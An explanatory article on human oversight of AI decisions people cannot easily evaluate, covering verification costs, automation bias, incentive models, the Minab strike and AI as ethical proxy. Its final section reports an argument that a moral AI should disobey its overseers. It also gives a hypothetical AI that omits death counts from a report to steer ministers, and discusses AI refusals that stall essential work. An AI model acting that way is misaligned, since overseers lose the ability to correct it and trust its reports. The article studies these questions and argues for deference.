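# Human oversight of AI decisions that exceed human ability to evaluate them

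## What it means for a decision to exceed human evaluation

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of having people review an AI system's decisions and correct the wrong ones. Laws and company policies rely heavily on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people oversee high-risk systems. The practice assumes that a competent person can tell a good decision from a bad one. That assumption is becoming less reliable because in some fields, above all mathematics, AI systems now produce results that very few people can assess. People hand over decisions partly because a system may decide better or faster than they would, which is also why they may be unable to tell whether it decided well.

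### Delegation, oversight and control

Delegation means giving a system authority to make a decision that a person would otherwise have made. Software that chooses which of a hospital's invoices to pay has this authority, while software that only adds them up does not. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) add that delegating also assigns responsibility, so somebody has to answer for the outcome. They sort tasks by features that include verifiability (how hard and expensive it is to validate the result), reversibility, and subjectivity (how far success is a matter of preference rather than fact). They conclude that when verifiability is low, the delegator needs either a highly trusted delegate or expensive, labour-intensive oversight.

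Oversight is people's ability to review a system's decisions and have them corrected, before or after those decisions take effect. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) identifies two abilities that oversight requires. These are causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what results from it, and epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to know when and how to intervene. The overseer also needs self-control and fitting intentions, because a bored or malicious overseer will fail. Someone with a stop button has causal power but lacks epistemic access if they don't know when to press it, which is usually the position of a person supervising a system more capable than themselves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) likewise defines oversight as monitoring and intervening, and attributes its success at catching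 errors to how detectable the errors are, how able the overseer is to spot them, and how well the available interventions work.

Regulators often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, but Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish them. For them, control is operational and is meant to prevent failures before or during the system's operation. Examples are a dose limit programmed into an infusion pump and an employee who must approve each output. Oversight happens after the event, or at the level of management and policy, and serves to detect problems, repair them and set incentives through means such as audits, appeals and liability. The distinction depends partly on what one counts as the system. A factory line with a human quality inspector can be described as a production process under oversight or as a single process with a built-in control. Manheim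 and Homewood's sense of "oversight" is narrower than the ordinary one, which includes the employee who approves outputs in advance.

The distinction between control and oversight matters because they make different demands on human understanding. A dose limit, for example, can control a system even if nobody evaluates the individual doses, provided that somebody could say beforehand what a dangerous dose is. When nobody can set limits in advance, because the context changes or the system has wide discretion, control depends on a person's judgement in the moment. Oversight always depends on detecting failures, so a reviewer who cannot detect them is not providing effective oversight.

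### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap is the difference between how good a system's decisions are and how well its overseers can judge them. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 95 good decisions out of 100, and its reviewers classify good and bad decisions alike with 80% accuracy. They will object to four of the five bad decisions and 19 of the 95 good ones, so 19 of their 23 objections are mistaken. If the system improves to 99 good decisions out of 100, the reviewers will still object to about 20 good decisions, but there will be only one bad decision to catch. An objection is then weak evidence that a decision is bad, even though the reviewers are as accurate as before.

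*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a related economic problem, the Measurability Gap between what AI agents can execute and what humans can afford to verify. Computing power and accumulated knowledge steadily lower the cost of automating a task, but verification stays expensive because it takes human time and feedback arrives slowly. The theory fits the early market for AI products fairly well, since customers can check chat, images and short pieces of code in seconds. Much of the gap is due to expense, so a bigger budget could narrow it, but Catalini, Hui and Wu think verification is infeasible for some long-running work.

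### What more time or staff would cure

Some decisions exceed human evaluation simply because they happen too fast. A car's fuel-injection system, one of Manheim and Homewood's examples, acts too quickly for anyone to supervise it live, and the same is true wherever harm occurs before a person can understand and react. Adding reviewers doesn't help, because each one still needs the same amount of time, but giving them more time solves the problem. Operators can do this by delaying decisions until someone has reviewed them, or by making decisions reversible, as a bank does when it claws back a fraudulent transfer it noticed too late to block.

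Volume is the opposite case, where there are too few people to evaluate the work. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounted in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems in mathematics on the night of 6 October 2026. For a later release of three more discoveries, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and reported that the company had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Adding people is a sensible remedy, but it is limited by how many people in the world are able to join. Managers know the same problem as span of control, the number of workers one person can supervise properly. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue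 or too many errors.

A decision can also exceed human evaluation because the reviewer lacks expertise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) identifies tasks that are easy for a specialist to supervise but hard for a non-specialist. An organisation facing such tasks should hire a specialist, but there may be none, because the system has gone beyond every human in the field. The organisation may also fail to notice that it needs one. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which deals with university mathematics, cites research that found only a weak correlation between students' confidence that they had understood technical material and their measured understanding. Manheim and Homewood distinguish between missing a mistake through ordinary fallibility, where further review can help, and lacking the understanding needed to find that type of mistake, where it cannot.

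Reasoning can also be too long or too messy to follow, even for people with all the right training. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits giving up on fully understanding some celebrated results, including the original proof of the PCP theorem, despite having seen the authors give talks on them. Sometimes, Fortnow writes, you have to trust the authors and whoever else has hopefully read the paper. As a new graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad, until every step seemed correct. But when Fortnow's supervisor, Michael Sipser, asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow had none. A different proof made the result clear years later. Splitting the pages among more readers would have helped less, since each could vouch only for a part. That may be enough for a proof, where correct steps add up to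 a correct whole, but an argument for a policy can be reasonable on every page and still leave out the most important consideration.

More staff or working hours don't help when the outcomes of a decision arrive too late. Waiting thirty years would settle many questions, but the decision would have had its effect long before then. Manheim and Homewood list slow detection and irreversibility among the main ways after-the-fact review fails. They also point to predictive policing, where feedback can mask a system's errors. Police who patrol where the software sends them record more crime there, and those records then seem to confirm the software's predictions.

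The hardest obstacle is the lack of any agreed standard of correctness. Even a reviewer with every relevant fact and unlimited time would have nothing to check the decision against, and adding reviewers would only add opinions. Long public deliberation might eventually produce a standard, but that is a political process that auditing cannot replace. Manheim and Homewood likewise concede that better oversight mechanisms alone cannot resolve the ethical dilemmas that AI poses.

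Even when people's inability to evaluate a decision can be remedied, meaningful oversight takes the time, attention and expertise that adopting the AI was supposed to free up. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) identifies this problem in policing.

### Hard to produce, easy to check

People can still sometimes check an answer they could not have produced. The classic example is a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks whether some way of setting variables to true or false satisfies every clause in a long formula. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". With 100 variables there are $2^{100}$ possible settings, so finding one that works can be extremely hard. Checking a proposed setting is routine, because it only requires confirming that each clause contains at least one true term.

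3-SAT was also the subject of one of the more striking AI results of 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that for some constant $c > 0$ every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$, where $n$ is the number of variables. A large body of results about the hardness of other problems assumed it. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, leaving aside a factor that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, is at most

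$$2^{\delta(n)\,n},$$

where $\delta(n)$ is a constant multiple of $\frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}$. Since $\delta(n)$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, the exponent eventually drops below $cn$ for every constant $c$. The result came with a proof in Lean, a formal language in which a computer program checks every inference, for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Fortnow's account in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) is candid about how an expert treats such a thing. Fortnow had not verified the proof, and called the hypothesis "toast" anyway.

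A Lean proof guarantees only the exact statement typed into Lean, so people still had the small job of confirming that the statement means what everyone takes it to mean. A day after the announcement, Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, without judging the proof itself. Szeider also worked out that the algorithm that attains the main bound is simply an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers everything that could fit in a computer's memory. The theorem is true but has no practical use as it stands, and it took a person to find this because a proof checker does not test for usefulness.

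*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that formal proof is less useful. If an AI's formal proof is short enough for people to inspect, they could have checked it informally, and if it is too long, they must trust the AI they set out to evaluate. This seems too pessimistic. A program checks the long proof, and its verdict does not depend on who or what wrote it, so people have to trust the checker and the formal statement but not the AI. The paper's other objection, that many important tasks resist formalisation altogether, is much stronger. Even mathematics can be hard to formalise. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a step so obvious that Fortnow did not mention it when presenting the proof on paper, yet it is very complicated to express in Lean. Barriers of that sort are falling quickly. The post begins by saying that OpenAI had released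 a different result, about randomised computation with very little memory, without a Lean proof, and an update adds that OpenAI has since posted one. Policy choices face a different barrier, because nobody knows what formal statement would need to be proved.

*Ascertaining Learning* states the general rule that checking takes less effort than producing only where a bounded check exists, and that everywhere else checking requires full competence in the task.

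### A health budget over thirty years

In a hypothetical case, a health service gives an AI its fixed annual budget to divide among treatments whose effects unfold over thirty years. The candidates include hip replacements, an expensive cancer drug, care for the dying, a programme that treats high blood pressure in people in their thirties, and a cure for hepatitis that prevents liver cancer decades later.

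A program can prove that the amounts the AI allocates stay within the budget and that no other division scores higher, given the AI's forecasts and the weights it puts on different benefits. That proof does not show whether the forecasts and weights themselves are right, and the two can go wrong in different ways.

A factual error is a mistake about what will happen. The AI might put a lot of money into the blood-pressure programme because it expects patients to keep taking their tablets for decades, when most will stop within five years. A value error is a mistake about how much different outcomes matter. The AI might forecast everything perfectly but count only years of life gained, so that care for the dying, which gains hardly any, loses nearly all its money. People can eventually discover the factual error by comparing the forecasts with what happened, but this will never reveal the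 value error, because the forecasts will still be correct after thirty years.

Choices that look technical can contain value judgements. Suppose that £10 million can buy either 1,000 years of healthy life now or 2,000 in 30 years. Economists commonly discount future benefits by some percentage a year. At 3.5%, the later benefit counts as $2000/1.035^{30}$, or about 713 years, so the money goes to patients now. At 1.5%, it counts as about 1,280 years, so the money goes to future patients. Evidence can inform the choice of rate, but no experiment can show how much people today ought to care about patients in 30 years.

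A good decision can also look wrong to reviewers. Suppose the AI withdraws the cancer drug and spends the money on hepatitis, and this is the right choice given accurate forecasts and the public's considered values. For years, reviewers will see the harm and almost none of the benefit. Patients who would have had the drug will die, and their families will write to the newspapers. The people who avoid liver cancer in year 25 because of the policy will never know it helped them. A reviewer in year five would see much the same thing if the AI had overrated the hepatitis treatment or given too little weight to people who are already ill. Correcting the first mistake requires better evidence and correcting the second requires different weights, but the good decision should be left in place.

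Hiring would help this health service a good deal. An annual budget leaves people time to review it, and with enough epidemiologists and a few months they could audit the AI's model piece by piece. But they still could not observe what happens in 2056 or look up how many hip replacements a dying patient's comfort is worth. On those points somebody has to rely on a judgement that nobody can check, and the AI may be offering one. This raises the questions of whether people can rely on the AI's ethical judgement and what they can still usefully do in either case.

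## Why checking can defeat the purpose of delegating

A reviewer can improve an AI's decisions only by changing some of them, so the review is pointless if the reviewer never overrides the AI. But if the reviewer judges every case afresh and overrides the AI whenever they disagree, the final decisions are exactly those the reviewer would have made without the AI.

The delegation dilemma grows out of this observation. Its premises are easier to judge one at a time:

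1. People delegated the decision because the AI decides better than they do, or faster.
2. Overriding every disagreement throws away whatever made the AI's decisions better, and judging every case afresh uses up the time that delegating saved.
3. Overriding nothing leaves every AI error in place.
4. Oversight therefore improves decisions only if reviewers override selectively, rejecting the AI's answer mainly in cases where their own is better.
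5. Reviewers who decide worse than the AI, or who have little time, cannot reliably pick out those cases.

If all of these claims are true, oversight takes time and effort without improving decisions. Most of them are hard to dispute, but the last is about people, and evidence can count against it.

In the earlier example, reviewers with 80% accuracy check an AI that gets 95 decisions out of 100 right, and they object to 23. If they act on every objection, and each override turns a good decision into a bad one or the reverse, they fix four decisions and spoil 19. That leaves 80 good decisions instead of 95, which is the reviewers' own level of accuracy.

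People have to monitor systems designed to improve on human performance, which Crootof, Kaminski and Price call a "basic tautological challenge" in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They credit the point to Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). They also describe the "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old engineering shorthand for lists of what men are better at and what machines are better at. Policymakers fall into it when they put a person beside a machine and expect the best of both, but the pair can just as easily combine human slowness with machine inflexibility.

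"Tautological" is a little too strong, because a reviewer who is worse than the AI overall can still know something about one case that the AI does not, for instance that a patient has just moved house and can no longer reach the clinic. Selective overriding is therefore possible in principle, and the dilemma depends on how well people do it and how long it takes them.

### The cost in time

Suppose that a decision takes a person 60 minutes and takes the AI almost no time. If a reviewer spends 60 minutes on a full check, delegating saves no time. A 5-minute check saves 55 minutes. Fully checking a random 5% of decisions takes an average of 3 minutes per decision and saves 57, the most of the three, but it misses 95% of isolated errors, which affect one case and share no cause with other errors.

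These figures exclude the time needed to correct errors. If one AI decision in ten is wrong, and the reviewer catches every error with the 5-minute check and redoes those decisions from scratch, that adds an average of 6 minutes per decision.

Sampling works much better against a fault that recurs. Suppose a flawed rule makes one decision in 50 wrong, and the AI makes 2,000 decisions. A 5% sample gives 100 full checks, and the chance that it includes at least one wrong decision is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. The checks take 100 hours, while making all the decisions by hand would take 2,000. But the reviewer still has to recognise the error, and may not be able to when the AI is the better judge.

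Someone who delegated to get better decisions rather than to save time may be happy to accept the full hour of review every time. But that hour is worthwhile only if the reviewer overrides the AI in the right cases.

### Whether people override the right decisions

Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested this in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They recruited people online to read profiles of criminal defendants and estimate how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Only some participants saw an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw it still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone, and they could not tell how accurate its predictions or their own were. They also responded to the score differently by race, raising their estimates for Black defendants and lowering them for white ones.

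Reviewing this and other research, Green concludes that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate but that people usually misjudge when to depart from it. Outside the laboratory, judges in several American jurisdictions have often overridden recommendations to release defendants. Green considers these overrides harmful because they raise detention rates and affect Black defendants more than others with the same risk score. The racial disparity is strong evidence of bad overriding. The higher detention rate is weaker evidence, since a judge may care more about preventing crime than the algorithm's designers did, which would be a disagreement about values. In one study that Green cites, however, staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

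*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of such experiments, though it is now dated. It pooled 106 experimental studies, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in tasks where people made decisions, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. Working together brought a gain when people alone had outperformed the AI and a loss when the AI had outperformed them.

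The systems in those studies are long out of date, so the average matters less today than the last finding. AI now outperforms people at far more tasks than it did in 2023. If the pattern still holds, human involvement will lower accuracy on more tasks than it did then. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of work on human-AI collaboration, still reports the same split between decision tasks and creative ones.

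People with AI advice generally do better than people without it, so a hospital that compares its doctors before and after buying a system will see an improvement, but not that the system would have done better by itself. The psychology magazine In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites a study of lung cancer diagnosis from CT scans in which experienced radiologists reached about 60% accuracy and an AI system 80%. Radiologists working with AI did worse than the AI alone, and similar results have come from baggage screening, face matching and the detection of fake reviews. The article attributes this partly to people underestimating AI and trusting human judgement more, but mainly to their wish to contribute something. People who are legally and morally responsible for a decision feel wrong approving everything the AI recommends, even when that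 would be the most accurate policy.

All these experiments use tasks with a right answer, so they measure how well people catch factual errors, not value errors. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, come closer to testing the latter, although they studied which AI advisor people choose, not whether people catch its mistakes. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third argued from the participant's values for the opposite option. Participants chose the third most often, 40% of the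 time, compared with 31% for the first.

Oversight would benefit if people wanted an AI to challenge them, but the preference for the dissenting advisor does not establish that they do. Park and colleagues worked out the favoured option from the questionnaire and did not ask participants what they would do, so some of those who chose the dissenting advisor may just have agreed with it. The preference also faded when participants considered giving the advisors new tasks. When asked whom they would consult on these tasks, participants answered "none of them" 12% of the time, compared with 38% when the advisor would act on their behalf. People evidently distinguish between hearing an AI's view and handing it the decision, but these answers do not show how well they would supervise it afterwards.

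### Automation bias and loss of skill

People can also override too rarely because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when available evidence shows it to be wrong. Green distinguishes omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, from commission errors, in which the person follows bad advice despite evidence against it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies that recorded error rates of around 55% when pilots could have found the problem by checking information in front of them.

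Police officers in London showed the same bias while using live facial recognition. They judged the system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate, even though nothing obliged them to follow it. The obvious remedies have often failed. Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify, and others in which explanations of the AI's reasoning made people trust it more even when it was wrong. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) also describes overreliance as a persistent problem despite researchers' various attempts to reduce it.

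Telling reviewers to be more or less sceptical does not solve this, because they have no way to tell the AI's good decisions from its errors. More sceptical reviewers catch more errors but also spoil more good decisions, and less sceptical reviewers do the reverse.

Advice can also change what a person cares about in a case. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople gave more weight to a defendant's risk, relative to other considerations, after seeing a risk score. Reviewers may therefore miss value errors. Suppose the AI dividing the health budget reports the years of life gained from every treatment but not comfort. Its reviewers may come to think mostly in years of life too, and then an allocation that neglects the dying will look reasonable to them.

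Delegation may also weaken the reviewer's skills. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which Crootof and colleagues cite on what they call "skill fade". Automation takes over the routine work that kept operators in practice and leaves them the unusual situations, which demand more skill. The World Economic Forum article applies the idea to a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writes none. Such a lawyer may no longer sense when somebody has strategically left out a clause. The article argues this without measuring any loss of skill, and the speed of the decline surely varies between professions.

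Its suggested remedy is regular practice without the system, just as pilots have to fly without the autopilot from time to time. This practice also takes working hours, but an organisation that already rechecks 5% of decisions could get some of it without adding hours by having reviewers decide those cases before they see the AI's answer.

### Why vigilance costs more as errors grow rarer

Even a perfectly rational reviewer with undiminished skills might stop checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and verify the result, or give it to an AI and use the result unchecked. The benefit of verifying is proportional to how often the AI is wrong, but verifying takes the same effort regardless. In a simplified, illustrative version of the model, if the AI's error rate falls from 35% to 5%, a worker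 needs seven times the checking ability before any checking is worthwhile.

A tiny difference in ability can also make a worker switch from careful work to blind delegation. For a given amount of checking, each extra task handed to the AI changes the worker's payoff by the same amount, so the worker does best by delegating everything or nothing. Because an employer may lose more from an error than the worker does, blind delegation can be sensible for the worker but bad for the employer, even without any psychological bias.

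The employer could pay for vigilance, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that the price rises as the AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A stripped-down version shows why. An employer pays a sum $R$ for each correct final decision. The AI errs with probability $p$, checking catches a share $q$ of the errors, and the effort of checking is worth $c$ to the reviewer. Checking raises the chance of a correct decision by $pq$, so a self-interested reviewer checks only if

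$$R \ge \frac{c}{pq}.$$

If the effort of checking is worth £2 and checking catches half the errors, $R$ must be at least £40 when the AI is wrong one time in ten. That minimum rises to £400 at one error in a hundred and £4,000 at one in a thousand. The employer pays $R$ on nearly every case, since the AI gets nearly every case right whether or not the reviewer checks.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that the problem is general. When pay rises linearly with accuracy, its expected cost grows at least in proportion to $1/p$. Other schemes, such as bonuses for overall accuracy, random spot checks or rewards for agreeing with other reviewers, may cost less, but the cost still grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The proof assumes that pay never drops below zero. An employer who could fine the reviewer £400 for each missed error would avoid this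 problem, since a careful reviewer facing one AI error in a hundred would expect to lose only £2 a case, but the threat of fines might make it hard to recruit reviewers.

According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, organisations in this position may reasonably delay adopting better AI, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends AI whose strengths and weaknesses across tasks are predictable, so that reviewers know where to look. This would help them override the AI selectively too.

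Yin and colleagues' neater solution is to plant errors. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer in a small share of cases where the employer already knows the right one, and pays the reviewer a bonus for each planted error they correct. In the example above, if 5% of cases contain a planted error, a bonus of £80 makes checking worthwhile and costs the employer £2 per case on average. Checking is then worthwhile whatever the AI's own error rate, provided reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. The method can keep competent reviewers attentive, but it doesn't make reviewers more competent, and it can't be used on questions whose right answer is unknown.

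### A school on a target list

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 put human review under severe time pressure. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform from Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar, satellite and drone imagery with intercepted communications in one picture of the battlefield, and proposed which units should attack and how. One strike on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ.

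Reviewers work in parallel and may have examined many targets days or years earlier, so a thousand strikes in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't mean that they had 86 seconds to review each target. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators get to review each package of intelligence is "exceedingly small".

How much AI was to blame is disputed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that former officials and others familiar with the campaign held human analysts responsible. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on an American target list for years, and people would have reviewed the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. On this account, AI might have prevented the disaster, because an internet search would have turned up the school.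 The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models were at fault, and that Anthropic's model Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

Later reports described a larger role for AI. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. These accounts can all be true, since a system can recommend a site from an old list compiled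 by people and a person can then approve it. President Trump has disputed American responsibility, telling reporters "I don't think it was us" (AP, 2026), although US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the targeting platform displayed alerts (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If the sources are right, this error was well within human ability to evaluate. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school had its own website. People failed to catch the error because checking would have slowed them down, and they were using the system for its speed.

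### Cheaper checks, and checks on rules

The Minab strike also points to a reply to the dilemma. Checking whether a building is a school is much quicker than deciding whether to attack it. A reviewer can look for a fact that would rule out the attack without redoing the whole decision, and it hardly matters for this check whether the AI is the better strategist. Where such checks exist, as they do for a proposed solution to a 3-SAT puzzle, a reviewer can override the AI selectively and still keep most of the time saved by delegating.

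Whether a check is worth its cost depends on the damage an error does. If checking costs the organisation $c$ per case and a missed error costs it $L$, checking pays for itself when the expected loss it prevents, $pqL$, is greater than $c$. Suppose a reviewer's time costs £60 an hour and the AI errs once in a hundred cases. A 5-minute check that catches half the errors pays for itself if a missed error costs more than £1,000. For an hour-long check that catches every error, the threshold is £6,000. Even the hour-long check is therefore worthwhile for a missile strike, while hardly any check is worthwhile for a routine email. These sums assume that the reviewer never changes a correct decision to a wrong one, so they overstate the value of checks by the reviewers in the experiments above.

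People can also check what produces the decisions instead of checking each one. Green recommends moving oversight from individual staff to the institution. If officials distrust an algorithm so much that they want staff to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it, and if it ignores something important, they should change it to take that into account. In the health service, debating whether to discount future benefits at 1.5% or 3.5% could settle more than spending a year reviewing the allocations line by line, and the debate would take the same few weeks however many treatments the AI was ranking.

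Track records are another substitute for case-by-case review. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine made the decision. Later checks avoid the time pressure of the original decision, and a pattern across many cases can reveal a fault that no reviewer would notice in one. But they come too late for the victims of the first mistakes, and rare disasters seldom appear in them. To be 95% confident that an AI fails less than once in 10,000 decisions, an organisation needs about 30,000 checked decisions in a row without a failure.

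Both methods are hard to apply to the health budget, because its track record will take thirty years to build and a reviewer who checks its rules still needs some idea of the right weights.

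## What it would take for an AI to stand in for human ethical judgement

Anyone who sets a health budget has to decide, for instance, how much a dying patient's comfort matters compared with extra years of life for someone younger. A health service that leaves this decision to an AI is using it as an ethical proxy, a system that makes ethical judgements on people's behalf and is supposed to represent theirs. Such a system might do at least three things. A predicting proxy works out what people would judge now. An informed proxy works out what they would judge if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. An independent proxy tries to judge what is right, whatever anybody thinks, so it represents people only if they want the right answer even when it differs from their own.

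### Three answers to one question

These proxies can disagree even when they share the same forecasts. Suppose again that £10 million buys either 1,000 years of healthy life now or 2,000 in 30 years, and add an infant vaccine that would yield 3,000 in 60 years. Most people, if asked today, would choose as though they discounted future health at 3.5% a year. After several weeks of evidence and argument they would settle on 1.5%. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that the correct rate is zero, because a year of healthy life matters equally whenever somebody lives it. The options are then worth the following numbers of present-day years:

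| Proxy | Discount rate | Treatment now | Benefit in 30 years | Vaccine (60 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting | 3.5% | 1,000 | 713 | 381 |
| Informed | 1.5% | 1,000 | 1,280 | 1,228 |
| Independent | 0% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

Each proxy funds a different programme, and each has done its own job perfectly.

People could catch a predicting proxy's mistakes fairly easily by using a survey to check whether they choose as the AI predicted. If they don't, the AI has made a factual error about people's values, which puts the wrong weights into the budget just as a value error would.

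Even a predicting proxy requires someone to decide which judgements count as current. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses how people's judgements about who should receive a donated kidney can change over time, and whether an AI should follow their latest answers, their earlier ones or some combination. Some participants' later answers may reflect views that had become well formed. Others answered repeated scenarios inconsistently, perhaps because they had not yet made up their minds or because they preferred to think each case through afresh. A designer who favours well-formed answers over recent ones has already begun to build an informed proxy.

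The best-known proposal for an informed proxy is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004. *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarises it as the idea that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would want if they were wiser, more intelligent and better informed, and had more time to deliberate, rather than on their current wishes, which are probably confused and inconsistent. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should follow, observes that the standard of correctness is still what humanity would want. The AI would therefore deceive people if idealised versions of them would endorse some kindly deception.

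A health service could partly test an informed proxy by briefing a random panel of citizens for a few weeks and comparing their verdict with the AI's prediction. But no panel can show what its members would think if they were much wiser. There may also be no single answer to find. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly constructs people's preferences rather than merely revealing them. A panel that hears from hospice nurses first might reach a different verdict from one that hears from hepatitis patients first. If the AI writes the briefing, it influences the verdict it is supposed to predict.

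Comparison with human opinion is a much weaker test of an independent proxy, because either the AI or the public could be wrong when they disagree. People could still catch a contradiction or a false factual premise, and they could reject a verdict so appalling that they are surer it is wrong than they are of the AI's competence. But an AI that used a discount rate of 1% when the right one was zero would not shock anybody. Choosing a theory of ethics for the AI in advance does not help much either. In *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), Lu reports an argument by Klincewicz and Frank that an AI built to detect objective moral facts may mistake human biases for facts, while one that treats morality as a matter of human attitudes may preserve the same biases.

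### A delegate that stops when told

Informed proxies and independent proxies may both have reason to go against the people they serve. *Against Coercion* (2026) takes the boldest position, arguing that if moral truths are objective, an AI that is a genuine moral agent is morally obliged to disobey when it discovers that the values people gave it contradict those truths.

Even an AI with correct values has a moral reason to accept correction while nobody can verify that its values are correct. It would know that people can't tell it apart from an equally confident AI with mistaken values. If confident AIs override people, the results will be terrible whenever the confidence is misplaced. Whether this reason outweighs the good the AI could do by disobeying presumably depends on the case.

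Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, would rather not build systems that face this choice. They propose supervised delegation, which lies between using AI as a tool and giving it full autonomy. A tool performs set tasks through a fixed interface, and a fully autonomous system pursues its own goals for as long as it runs. A delegate decides how to carry out a task but has no lasting goals beyond what people have asked of it. People monitor and evaluate what it does.

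Tallinn and Ngo contrast this with aligning an AI to the values that fully informed versions of ourselves would hold. They argue that people would then no longer be the authority on what the AI should aim for. An AI that believes it understands people's values better than they do might hide information from them or disobey explicit instructions. For example, the health service's AI might predict that ministers will restore funding for the cancer drug if they see how many patients will die without it, and that they would regret this on reflection. It could then leave the number of deaths out of its report to serve their informed judgement.

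Tallinn and Ngo's safeguard is the principle of deference, which is to be wary of designing AIs that take actions even when the people in charge explicitly tell them not to. Here the AI defers to people, although "deference" more often describes people acting on an AI's judgement without checking its reasons. The principle deliberately leaves room for an AI to refuse an instruction to act, which Tallinn and Ngo think it plausible that an AI should sometimes do, especially if the action is illegal or unethical. The health service's AI could therefore refuse to falsify waiting lists, but could not move money to the hepatitis programme after ministers had forbidden it.

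Letting an AI refuse to carry out decisions it considers unethical works best when doing nothing is reasonably safe. If an AI that sets a health service's budget refuses to issue one it considers unethical, clinics will run out of money, and the refusal may do more damage than the budget would have. The health service would need a fallback, such as repeating last year's allocation.

Tallinn and Ngo accept that a delegate won't do useful things outside its task or stop its user from making a series of bad choices. If the AI is right about hepatitis and ministers overrule it, some people will get liver cancer that could have been prevented. But the health service gets a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone working out whether the AI's ethics are correct. Supervisors only have to notice whether it acted outside its instructions, which Tallinn and Ngo point out is much easier than evaluating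 the long-term consequences of its actions.

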